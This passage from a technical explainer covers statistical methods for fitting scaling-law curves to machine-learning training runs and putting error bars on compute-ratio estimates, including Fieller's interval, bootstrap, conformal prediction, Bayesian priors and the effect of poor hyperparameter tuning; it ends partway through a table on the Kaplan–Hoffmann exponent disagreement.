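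With five points, AICc can be calculated for the line but not for a curve with one more parameter. With six, it can be calculated for both, but it favors the more flexible curve only if that curve's sum of squared residuals is about 148 times smaller than the line's. A law with one break needs at least nine points. When two curves have the same number of parameters, their penalties are equal and only the residuals matter, but the residuals are practically identical for the line and the 0-to-100% sigmoid. The materials study used AICc to choose a formula for loss across many combinations of dataset size and model size, which is a very different situation from having one short series of baseline models.

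Cross-validation hides some of the measurements, fits the curve to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the hidden ones. Hiding one of three scores leaves two, which are too few to fit any three-parameter curve. When each score is hidden in turn, a line and the 0-to-100% sigmoid both predict 42% for the bottom score, 49% for the middle one, and 60% for the top one. The power law in error rate without a floor does better, predicting 58.3% for the top score, so cross-validation would select that curve and its ratio of 760. But if the largest baseline model had scored 60%, the line and the sigmoid would have predicted all three scores perfectly, and cross-validation would have favoured them.

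More data doesn't completely fix this, because hiding points at random mostly tests interpolation. Bryant and Liu compared formulas on small language models trained on simple stories. In random cross-validation, their own formula had a typical error of 0.076 in the logarithm of the loss, while a rival called Farseer had 0.258. When they instead hid the tenth of the runs that used the most compute, Farseer did better, with 0.127 against 0.183. Hiding the largest runs is therefore a more informative test for extrapolation, and Caballero and colleagues use it to choose the number of breaks in their laws. In the worked example, that would leave only the two smaller models to fit the curve.

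### What else can inform the choice

A known limit is the simplest way to supply some of the information missing from the data. Bryant and Liu set the upper limit of the loss at the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, because a model that has learned nothing would give every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this limit is 10.37, and calculating it requires no measurements.

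When several curves fit about equally well, a theory of why performance improves can help choose between them. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI agents improve with time spent in an environment, found that several S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, so the researchers chose one based on a proposed mechanism. They let y be the share of the attainable score that an agent has already unlocked, and argued that progress requires both unlocked abilities to build on and locked ones still to gain. If y grows with the logarithm of time at a rate proportional to y(1 − y), it follows a sigmoid. A different mechanism, in which the agent simply makes repeated attempts, would have led to another S-shaped curve. The researchers had separate evidence against this alternative, because agents that kept what they had learned beat repeated attempts with the same total budget. Such independent evidence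 is important because a mechanism chosen after seeing the scores would otherwise be little better than a curve chosen by eye.

Related measurements can also help. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* uses the same floor for all the training algorithms it compares, so every run helps estimate that floor. This is reasonable if the floor reflects the unpredictability of the text, which does not depend on the algorithm. *Hinted Scaling Laws* makes the test questions easier by adding different amounts of hints, then fits one joint curve in compute and hint level to predict how the largest models in a family will score without hints. A small model that fails the original questions may still answer some of the hinted ones, which makes its results useful for the fit.

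Borrowing a curve from a different benchmark is riskier, because two tasks may improve differently. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls this diversity a major obstacle to extrapolating benchmark performance, and tries to predict scaling without assuming a formula.

If none of this singles out one curve, the researcher can report the results of several. In the worked example, they would report that the seven curves give ratios from 200 upwards, and that a ratio exists under one possible continuation of the baseline but not under another. The direct comparison with the largest baseline model needs no curve, and it still establishes a ratio above 10. The range from 200 upwards covers only the forms the researcher tried, so it is not a confidence interval.

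### The standard fitting procedure

Even after choosing a formula, the researcher has to find the parameter values that fit best. For loss curves, most studies follow the third of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The formula is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The fit has to estimate five numbers: E, A, B, α and β.

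The procedure compares the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so that a 1% error counts equally at any level of loss. It then adds up the Huber loss, a penalty on each residual r. The penalty is r²/2 up to a threshold δ, which Hoffmann and colleagues set at 0.001. Beyond δ it is δ × (|r| − δ/2), which grows linearly with the size of the residual. A run that misses the curve by 1% therefore gets about a fifth of the penalty it would get under ordinary least squares, and one failed run cannot distort the whole curve. This protection requires enough other runs to show which one is unusual. With three points and three free parameters, the curve can fit a failed run as closely as a good one.

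No formula gives the best values directly, so a computer starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the total penalty. This search can get stuck at values that no small adjustment improves, even though a better fit exists elsewhere. The original procedure therefore runs the search from each of 4,500 combinations of starting values on a grid and keeps the best result.

The details vary between studies. Bryant and Liu used a threshold of 0.05 and 30 random starting points for most formulas. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) found that the best parameter values changed with the threshold until it reached 0.1.

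### Equally good fits with very different forecasts

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) tested how much predictions can vary under this procedure. They took four published scaling ladders of 81 to 149 runs each, including those of Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the five-parameter formula from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other sets of parameter values that fitted the same runs at least as well, and kept the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run.

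The two extreme curves reached the same target loss at amounts of compute that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Both curves were at least as good as the one the standard procedure would have reported, so a researcher following that procedure would not have known the other forecasts existed. The true ranges may be wider, because the search could have missed more extreme curves.

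Part of the disagreement came from poor optimisation. The standard fits had total penalties 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value. More starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 ladder, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

A synthetic example shows that better optimisation would not solve the whole problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten measurements between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, with 2% noise, from a curve whose slope changes at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They fitted the usual power law with a floor and found two fits within 1% of the lowest possible penalty. At 300 times the largest run, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. They call this the Rashomon effect, a statistical term from a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

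Different curves can fit the same points because a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. A curve with a higher floor and a faster approach to it can look almost the same over the measured range as one with a lower floor and a slower approach. A compute ratio taken from the baseline's curve is therefore uncertain too. If the new method's loss is far below that of the baseline's largest run, a reported ratio of 5 could come from a curve that fits the data no better than one that gives 50.

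### Searching every possible fit

Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound to find all the good fits rather than just one. They first rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter can only raise the predicted loss at the measured points. They then divide the possible parameter values into boxes, each covering a range for every parameter. For each run, the lowest and highest corners of a box give the lowest and highest losses that any fit in the box can predict.

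Suppose all the fits in a box predict a loss between 2.1 and 2.3 for some run, but the measured loss was 2.5. Every fit in the box then misses that run by at least 0.2. The computer converts the smallest possible miss for each run into a penalty and adds up the penalties. No fit in the box can have a lower total. If this total is higher than the penalty of the best fit found so far, the computer discards the box without examining individual fits. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half.

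When the search ends, the best remaining fit is provably within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest predictions at a larger scale among all fits within that tolerance. For the three-parameter formula in the synthetic example, computing each limit took less than a minute. For the five-parameter formula on real ladders, certifying the limits to a tight enough tolerance exceeded the researchers' computing budget, so the range of 14 to 146 times came from an ordinary search.

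This method is guaranteed not to miss any good fit of the chosen formula, but it doesn't test whether the formula is right. In the synthetic example, the certified range for the predicted loss at 3 × 10²³ FLOP is 0.12 to 0.24, but the true curve that generated the data gives about 0.045. The true curve slows down after a break and has no floor. The fitted formula has no break, so it can represent the slowdown only as the approach to a floor. The guarantee also applies only to the measurements used, and a different random seed could have produced different ones.

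### Which forms extrapolate best

With enough runs, researchers can test formulas on models they left out of the fit. Bryant and Liu compared six on nine datasets, four from their own experiments and five from published language-model studies. Their own formula is

loss = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the fixed loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of training examples counting repetitions, and D is the number of different examples. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model so large for its data that it memorises examples instead of learning general patterns. The fraction h/(1 + h) is a sigmoid in the logarithm of h, so the loss stays between E and L₀. The formula reduces to the one used for Chinchilla when h is small, memorisation is negligible and no data repeats.

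The table gives typical errors, measured in the logarithm of the loss, when the researchers held out roughly the tenth of the runs that used the most compute. "Repeated data" extends the Chinchilla formula by giving less weight to text the model has already seen. M4 is an S-shaped curve in a single variable, and Farseer lets the loss floor and the exponent for data depend on model size.

| Formula | Free parameters | Chinchilla runs | Farseer runs | Simple stories |
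|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.167 |
| Repeated data | 7 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.079 |
| M4 | 3 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.331 |
| Broken law, two breaks | 9 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.336 |
| Farseer | 9 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.127 |
| Bryant and Liu | 8 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.183 |

Bryant and Liu ran two tests on each of the nine datasets, one holding out the runs that used the most compute and the other holding out those with the most unique data. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, and in those 16 the best rival's error was a median of 1.5 times as large. On simple stories, the repeated-data formula had less than half their formula's error when the highest-compute runs were held out. On handwritten digits, the Chinchilla formula did slightly better than theirs when the runs with the most unique data were held out. Because of these failures, they recommend putting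 an interval around each forecast, based on how far off earlier extrapolations were.

The result is good evidence for the formula in the settings the researchers tested, but those settings had plenty of data. Even the smallest dataset had 35 runs, and the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from narrow margins there. Five baseline models are too few to fit a formula with eight free parameters.

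The number of parameters does not explain the ranking, since the broken law has nine and did no better than M4, which has three. Broken laws did better in Caballero and colleagues' tests, where they extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, against four simpler forms. Caballero and colleagues scaled one quantity at a time, which is what the formula describes. Bryant and Liu instead varied model size, data and training length together and gave the broken law a single number combining all three, so it could not separate their effects.

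Removing a parameter can improve a forecast. When Bryant and Liu replaced the separate exponents γ and δ with a shared one, their formula's extrapolations improved slightly on the published language-model data, where few runs helped distinguish the two exponents. The same change made the error nine times larger on the handwritten-digit runs that used the most compute, because those experiments had varied model size and data independently and the exponents differed.

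A close fit to existing runs is weak evidence that a formula will predict new ones well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's average penalty for prediction errors was about ten times larger on held-out runs than on fitted ones. A formula's assumptions matter more than the range of shapes it can take. Caballero and colleagues (2026) compared four formulas that can all approximate the same curves, given enough breaks. The one with the most built-in assumptions, about things like overfitting and the loss of an untrained model, extrapolated best on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks.

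## Error bars for a compute ratio

The seven curves fitted to the running example disagree because they have different shapes. Even if everyone agreed that the baseline follows a straight line, the compute ratio would still be very uncertain, because slightly different scores would have given a different slope. The fitted line has an R² of 0.996 and gives a ratio of about 200, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to more than 10¹².

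### The standard error of the slope

The standard error of an estimate measures how much it would typically vary if the researcher repeated all the measurements. For the slope b of a fitted line it is

SE(b) = s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², with s = √(RSS / (n − 2))

where xᵢ is the logarithm of each baseline model's compute, x̄ is the average of these, and s is the scatter around the line, estimated from the sum of the squared residuals (RSS) of the n baseline models. The slope is more precise when the scatter is small or the models span a wide range of compute.

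In the running example, the logarithms are 0, 1 and 2, so the sum under the root is 2. The residuals are −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33 points, which makes s about 0.82 points and the standard error of the slope about 0.58. The slope of 9 is almost 16 times its standard error, so the estimate looks very precise.

With plenty of data, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. With little data, s is a rough estimate and may by chance be far too small. Student's t distribution corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger factor that depends on the degrees of freedom. For a straight-line fit, the factor is 12.7 with three baseline models (one degree of freedom), 4.3 with four, 3.2 with five and 2.2 with twelve.

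The interval for the slope in the example is therefore 9 ± 7.3 points per order of magnitude, or 1.7 to 16.3. If the gap stays at 20.7 points, the steepest slope gives a compute ratio of 18 and the shallowest gives more than 2 × 10¹².

### Fieller's interval

This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the gap, which comes from the height of the fitted line. The logarithm of the ratio is the quotient gap/b, and both the gap and b contain error. Fieller's theorem gives an interval for such a quotient.

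Let θ be a candidate value for the logarithm of the ratio. If θ is correct, then gap − θ × b should be zero apart from noise. The standard error of this difference is easy to calculate because it involves no division. In the example, it is s × √(1/3 + θ²/2), where the first term comes from the height of the line and the second from its slope. (The formula is this simple because the new method's compute sits at the middle of the baseline's range on the logarithmic axis. Elsewhere, the errors in the gap and the slope are correlated.) The interval contains every θ for which the difference is within 12.7 standard errors of zero:

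|20.67 − 9θ| ≤ 12.7 × 0.82 × √(1/3 + θ²/2)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality, which holds for θ between 1.15 and 12.5. The ratio is 10^θ, so its interval runs from about 14 to about 3 × 10¹².

A chart of the fitted line and its 95% confidence band gives the same interval. The band is narrow near the middle of the data and widens towards both sides. Its upper edge reaches 70% at about 140 units of compute, and its lower edge at about 3 × 10¹³. Dividing both by the new method's 10 units gives the limits for the ratio. Zhao and Ren illustrate this widening with simulated training runs, and note that their band holds only if the floor and the power law are right. Fieller's interval also holds only if its assumptions are right, namely that the baseline follows a straight line with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance.

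The upper limit is implausibly high because three scores are only weak evidence against an almost flat baseline. The interval also depends heavily on the confidence level. At 80%, the t factor is only 3.1 and the interval runs from about 78 to about 770.

### When the interval has no upper limit

If the slope's 95% confidence interval includes zero, the data are consistent with a baseline that never improves, and the compute ratio has no upper limit. Three baseline models leave one degree of freedom, so this happens whenever the slope is less than 12.7 times its standard error, or equivalently when R² is below 0.994. With four models, an R² of about 0.90 is enough for a finite limit.

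In the running example, the ratio only just has an upper limit. On a 500-question benchmark, three fewer correct answers from the largest baseline model would lower its score to 57.4% and remove that limit. If the model had scored 56%, the acceptable ratios would have been those above about 5 and those below about 0.001. The ratios below 0.001 come from lines that slope downwards and so reach 70% at a smaller amount of compute. A researcher who is sure that the baseline improves with compute can discard them and report a ratio above 5.

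If the score had been 60% instead, the three baseline scores would have fallen exactly on a line, the estimated scatter would have been zero, and the interval would have contained only the value 100. That would not show that the ratio is exactly 100, because the 95% guarantee applies to the procedure over many repetitions. With one degree of freedom, the width of any single interval depends mostly on how well the three points happened to line up.

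### Noise from the number of questions

The noise can also be estimated without the residuals. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly and the benchmark has m independent questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/m). For a score near 50%, this is about 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of graduate-level science with 198 questions, and 2.2 points on a benchmark with 500 questions. Because the noise is now known in advance, the factor returns to 1.96.

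| Source of the noise estimate | Typical noise | Factor | Interval, new score treated as exact | Interval, new score's error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | 0.8 points | 12.7 | 14 to 3 × 10¹² | 6 to 7 × 10¹² |
| 198 questions | 3.5 points | 1.96 | 26 to 110,000 | 17 to 170,000 |
| 500 questions | 2.2 points | 1.96 | 46 to 3,300 | 36 to 4,300 |

The interval based on 198 questions is narrower than the one based on residuals, although it assumes over four times as much noise. The residual-based interval is wider because it multiplies 0.8 points by a t factor of 12.7, which gives about 10 points, while 3.5 times 1.96 gives about 7. With 3.5 points of question noise, three baseline scores would fall this close to a line only about 18% of the time. The t factor allows for residuals that are small by chance, and it is so large because it must also cover more extreme cases than this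 one.

The estimate from the residuals reflects every source of scatter that differs between models, including luck in training. The estimate from the question count covers only the choice of questions, so its interval is too narrow if training runs vary much. The interval can also be too wide, because all the models usually answer the same questions. An unusually easy set would raise all the scores together, leaving the slope and the gap almost unchanged.

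The last column of the table adds the error in the new method's own score. For the residuals, this assumes that the new score has the same scatter as the baseline scores, because scatter can't be estimated from a single measurement. Including this error turns the confidence band around the line into a prediction band, which describes where a new measurement should fall. The added error affects the lower limit more than the upper limit, because the lower limit depends mostly on the gap and the upper limit mostly on the slope.

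The direct comparison with the largest baseline model is much more reliable. It depends only on the new method's 70% being a real improvement on the baseline's 58%. With 198 questions, a 12-point lead is about 2.5 standard errors, and if the two models were equally good, a lead that large in the same direction would occur less than 1% of the time. The resulting bound of 10 is higher than one of the lower limits in the table.

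### The delta method

Few studies of scaling use Fieller's interval, because it applies to a quotient and most scaling curves are not straight lines. The delta method works for almost any formula. It asks how much the result would change if each fitted parameter changed slightly, then combines these sensitivities with the uncertainty of the parameters. For the logarithm of the compute ratio, in the example, it gives

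SE(θ) ≈ √(SE(gap)² + θ² × SE(b)²) / b

which is about 0.16. With the t factor of 12.7, the interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to about 19,000. With 1.96, it would run from 98 to 400, which is how a careless calculation can make three points look informative.

Even with the right factor, the delta interval differs greatly from Fieller's. The delta method treats the effect of an error in the slope as proportional to the error's size, but lowering the slope by 5 points raises the ratio much more than raising it by 5 points reduces the ratio. The delta interval is symmetric on a logarithmic axis, so here it is too low at both ends. It also always has an upper limit, even when the slope could be zero. The two methods agree closely only when the slope is many times larger than its margin of error.

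*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025) used the delta method with a t factor to compare two ways of training models on images and their captions. CLIP learns to match each image to its caption, and MaMMUT also learns to write captions. The researchers fitted a four-parameter curve to the error rates of many smaller models and predicted the accuracy of larger ones on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

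For CLIP, they predicted 79.6%, with a 95% interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. Another group had already trained such a model, and it scored 79.2%. For MaMMUT, they predicted 82.0%, with an interval from 81.5% to 82.6%, but the model they then trained scored 80.3%. They attribute the shortfall to repeated data. The large run went through its 1.4 billion image–caption pairs about nine times, whereas the curve came from runs with little repetition. This is plausible, and the large CLIP model, which had just as much repetition, also scored below its prediction. The delta method could not have allowed for this effect, because its interval describes the uncertainty of the fitted parameters and assumes that the same curve still applies to the large run.

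### The bootstrap

The bootstrap computes an interval by simulation instead of a formula. The researcher draws a new dataset of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some measurements appear more than once and others not at all. They refit the curve, record the result and repeat this thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results.

With three baseline models, there are only ten distinct datasets to draw. One of them contains all three models. In three more, the same model appears three times and there is no slope to estimate. The other six contain two different models, one of them twice, and the line passes exactly through both. The possible ratios in the running example are therefore:

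| Models in the resample | Share of draws | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 in 27 | 200 |
| Smallest and middle | 6 in 27 | 100 |
| Middle and largest | 6 in 27 | 320 |
| Smallest and largest | 6 in 27 | 220 |
| Only one | 3 in 27 | undefined |

If the researcher drops the undefined cases, the bootstrap interval runs from 100 to 320. Repeating the procedure a million times would not change this. The interval is so narrow because the bootstrap estimates scatter only from the data, and these three points happen to lie almost on a line. There are 126 distinct resamples with five models and about 92,000 with ten, so the shortage of distinct resamples soon disappears as models are added.

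Even with a larger dataset, the bootstrap measures only how much the fitted curve would move if the runs were resampled. It does not measure how far a new run might fall from the curve or any consistent error from using the wrong formula. The interval keeps shrinking as runs accumulate, even if the formula is wrong. Bryant and Liu use the bootstrap to show the uncertainty of their fits but warn against using it for new predictions. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) calculated bootstrap intervals for the exponents of loss curves and found that leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent less than half as large as it should be. Refitting the same incomplete formula to resampled runs would repeat that error.

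The uncertainty that a bootstrap interval covers also depends on what the researcher resamples. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) reports intervals from 10,000 resamples of the models held out for testing, with the fitted curves left unchanged. The paper notes that these intervals exclude uncertainty from curve fitting and from training seeds (the random numbers that set a model's starting values and the order of its data).

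### The Chinchilla intervals

The Chinchilla study reported the best-known example of a bootstrap interval that was much too narrow. Its third method fits a five-parameter formula, which implies that the best model size grows as compute^a, with a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 245 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. It left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240 runs. Its estimate of a was 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018 from 4,000 bootstrap resamples. An 80% interval would be about 0.05 wide, about 50 times wider than the one Hoffmann and colleagues published. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would require about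 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000, while Hoffmann and colleagues had a little over 400.

One of the original authors later explained that the team had averaged the penalty over the runs instead of adding it up. This caused the optimizer (the program that searches for the best parameter values) to stop too early, both in the main fit and in the bootstrap. In each resample, the parameters hardly moved from their starting values, so the results were nearly identical. The resulting narrow interval therefore didn't show how precisely the runs determined the exponent.

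*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed the correction using a different chart from the same study. Its software recovered 115 runs from the coordinates stored in the file, which is more precise than reading colours, and the resulting interval was about 0.045 wide. The paper also reproduced the narrow interval by starting the search in every resample from the finished fit, a common way to save time. A bootstrap therefore needs a full, independent search in every resample, especially since quite different curves can fit the same runs almost equally well.

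The correction also changed how much training text the third method recommends. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per model parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20. The new fit agrees with 20, but for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found it consistent with ratios from 4 to 40. The range is tenfold even though the fit used 240 runs of a single recipe, far more data than most compute ratios are based on.

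### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a method's past forecasting errors to build an interval for its next forecast. Since these are errors against real measurements, they include noise in new runs and mistakes due to the wrong formula. Bryant and Liu apply it to extrapolation as follows:

1. Sort the runs by compute and fit the curve to the lowest 40%.
2. Predict the loss of every run above the cut, and record each error in the logarithm of the loss.
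3. Raise the cut by five percentage points and repeat, stopping once it passes 85%.
4. Sort all the errors, and find the limits that leave 5% of them on each side.
5. Apply these limits to the new prediction to get a 90% interval.

The interval can be lopsided. If the curve has usually predicted too low a loss, more of the interval lies above the new prediction.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new error could just as well have appeared anywhere among the old ones. Bryant and Liu therefore test the curve only on runs with more compute than those used to fit it. But if the new run lies much further beyond the data than the test runs did, its error will probably be larger than the recorded ones.

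A small dataset also contains too few errors. To leave 5% on each side, the procedure needs at least 19, because with fewer the required limit would lie beyond the largest error observed. The running example provides only one, the two-point miss when a line through the two smaller baseline models predicts the largest. With one past error, conformal prediction can guarantee only that the next error will be no larger half the time. Even this guarantee does not apply here, because the test extrapolated one order of magnitude beyond the fitted models, while the fitted line reaches 70% about 1.3 orders of magnitude beyond the largest baseline model.

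### Bayesian fitting

A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a probability distribution over curves, chosen before seeing the data. It then gives more weight to the curves that match the measurements. This always produces an interval, even from one or two points, but with so little data the prior strongly influences the answer.

Suppose the noise in the running example is 3.5 points per score. One researcher expects a slope of about 6 points per order of magnitude and another expects about 12, both with a standard deviation of 3. Combining these priors with the measured slope of 9 gives estimates of 7.8 and 10.2. If the gap stays fixed at 20.7 points, the first researcher gets a ratio of about 450, with a 95% interval from 62 to 130,000. The second gets about 105, with an interval from 30 to 1,600. Neither prior is unreasonable and the measurements are the same, but the upper limits differ by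 a factor of about 80.

In more complicated methods, the influence of the prior is harder to see. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on many artificial scaling curves to predict the end of each curve from its beginning. Given a few real measurements, the network then produces a probability distribution for the later ones. The artificial curves are the prior. Some fall smoothly, some have up to three breaks, and some rise for a while before falling again. The method predicted real scaling curves better than the alternatives, particularly when data was limited.

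The researchers had to decide what the network should predict after the last measurement. A flat series might mean that the curve has reached its floor, or that a sharp drop is still to come. When a curve was falling at the point where they hid the rest, they allowed no further breaks after that point. They argue that otherwise almost anything could happen and the uncertainty would be excessive. This is a sensible choice for making useful forecasts, but a narrow interval is then no evidence against a later break, because the researchers excluded that possibility before the network was given any real data.

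### Borrowing from other model families

A prior is easier to defend if it comes from measurements of many other models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) analyses 285 language models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks, so most families had only one or two models. It describes each family by four hidden abilities, roughly mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. Each ability grows with model size and the amount of training text at a rate shared by all families, but its starting level varies by family. A few small models are then enough to estimate a family's starting levels, because the growth rates can be estimated from the other families.

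To predict a larger model's score, the researchers draw plausible values for the shared parameters, then for the family's abilities, and finally for the score. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the scores as a prediction interval. They tested this on models such as Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, with smaller models from the same families in the data. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores.

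Most of the intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, were wide. The width came mainly from variation in the scores rather than uncertainty about the parameters, so fitting the same parameters more precisely would not narrow the intervals much. Performance on these two benchmarks also doesn't rise cleanly with model size. Both the noisy scores and the weak slope make such benchmarks bad for estimating compute ratios.

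The shared slope is also the method's main assumption. If a family improves unusually quickly or slowly with scale, the method treats this as noise, and the error grows as the extrapolation extends further. Cai and colleagues suggest letting the slope vary between families in future work.

With enough data, researchers can check whether their intervals are well calibrated by counting how often they contain the actual result. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a neural network's 80% intervals for benchmark accuracy contained 77.6% of the actual results, which is close to the target. A researcher with three baseline models and one new method has too little data to do this check.

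### Which errors each method covers

At least five kinds of error affect a compute ratio. First, a different set of questions would have given different scores. Second, training the same model again with a different seed would have given a slightly different model. Bryant and Liu examined a published collection of runs in which 18 combinations of model size, data and training length appeared more than once. The repeated runs typically differed by 0.027 in loss, but for three combinations the spread was between 0.17 and 0.36, as large as the typical forecasting error of the formulas they tested. Outsiders who see one run per model size cannot tell whether repeated runs would differ by a little or a lot.

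These two kinds of noise lead to a third error, in the fitted curve's parameters. The fourth comes from choosing the wrong functional form, and the fifth from wrong compute figures. The table shows which errors each method covers when there are enough models for it to work properly.

| Method | Questions | Training seeds | Parameters | Functional form | Compute estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
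| Fieller, noise from question count | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Fieller or delta method, noise from residuals | yes | yes | yes | only visible misfit | random errors in the baseline |
| Bootstrap over models | yes | yes | yes | no | random errors in the baseline |
| Conformal prediction | yes | yes | yes | within the distances tested | random errors in the baseline |
| Bayesian fitting | if the noise model includes them | if the noise model includes them | yes | only curves in the prior | only if the prior includes them |

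Only conformal prediction tests the functional form against results beyond the fitted range, and it needs the most data. With a small dataset, researchers can calculate Fieller's interval for a straight line and separately report how much the ratio changes when they fit other curves. The two uncertainties add, so neither range alone is wide enough.

The last column is the weakest. Random mistakes in the baseline's compute figures push points off the curve, which adds scatter. A mistake that affects all the baseline models equally adds no scatter, and neither does a mistake in the new method's compute figure. If the new method used twice as much compute as the researcher assumed, the true ratio would be half the reported one, but the interval would be no wider.

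## How badly tuned models and guessed compute distort the points

Some errors grow or shrink steadily as models get larger. They tilt the whole curve but can leave the points as close to it as before, so they may not show up in the residuals. Statistical intervals don't account for these errors because they are calculated on the assumption that each point misses the curve by chance, regardless of model size.

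### How poor tuning changes the slope

Before training a model, researchers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many tokens each step uses). Poor choices raise the loss and lower benchmark scores, and the effect is usually largest for small models.

Suppose the baseline scores in the running example, 40%, 50% and 58%, are what well-tuned models would achieve. Poor tuning lowers the smallest model's score by four points and the middle one's by two, but doesn't affect the largest, so the researcher measures 36%, 48% and 58%. The slope rises from 9 to 11 points per order of magnitude, and the compute ratio falls from 200 to about 115. The residuals and the slope's standard error don't change, and R² improves slightly, from 0.996 to 0.997.

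The slope is too steep because part of the measured improvement comes from the tuning penalty disappearing as models get larger. The fitted line continues that improvement beyond the largest model, where there is no penalty left to remove. It therefore overstates the baseline's performance at high compute, which makes the new method's ratio too low.

For small improvements, the bias is in the opposite direction. At 10 units, the badly tuned line is two points below the well-tuned one, which widens the gap between the baseline and the new method. If the new method had scored 52%, poor tuning of the baseline would have raised the new method's ratio from 2.0 to 2.7. The two lines cross at 100 units, so ratios below 10 are too high and ratios above 10 are too low. A researcher who tunes the new method carefully but copies the baseline's settings from an old paper will therefore exaggerate a small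 gain.

### How much tuning a scaling law needs

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the loss formula used for Chinchilla to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions at 268 million. For each size, they tried random combinations of seven hyperparameters and kept the best results. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy to estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but predicted the larger model's loss poorly. Its predictions were accurate only with 256.

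Small models needed the most searching. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character (a form of the loss) of the best achievable result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore get that close about 28% of the time for the smallest model and 73% of the time for the larger one. Giving every model the same small number of tries will tend to produce the tilt in the example above.

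Larger models also depend on fewer settings. Lourie and colleagues estimate an effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which falls to one as models grow. After M random tries, the expected shortfall from the best loss shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). Doubling the number of tries therefore cuts the shortfall by about 75% if γ is 1, but by only about 29% if γ is 4.

Small models take little compute to train. If model size and training text grow in proportion, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or about 65,000 at 4 million. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also reduced the squared prediction error, by 98%, but a recognisable law had already appeared without it.

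Even with good tuning, distant extrapolation was unreliable. Lourie and colleagues compared several independent fits, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread far apart beyond it, because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed widely. Some of that spread may be leftover tuning error, since 128 is only half the number of combinations that had given an accurate law. But small models' losses are also far above the irreducible loss, so they provide little information about its value.

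This can reverse a comparison between two methods. Lourie and colleagues compared putting the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, before each main block ("pre-norm") and after it ("post-norm"). Pre-norm did better at the sizes they trained. The fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one. Post-norm was also much harder to tune, even though they tried about four times as many combinations for it at the two smaller sizes. They favour pre-norm, partly because a design whose good settings are hard to find is worse in practice.

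### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The best-known case of a tilted curve is the disagreement over how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. both found that the best size grows as a power of compute. Kaplan et al. first measured an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to correct for batches that were too large for small models. Hoffmann et al. found about 0.50.

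Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the higher exponent and then removed its causes one at a time. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. These are their results on one of two datasets:

| Change to the setup | Exponent (95% interval) | R² | Growth in model size for 1,000 times the compute |
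|---|---|---|---|
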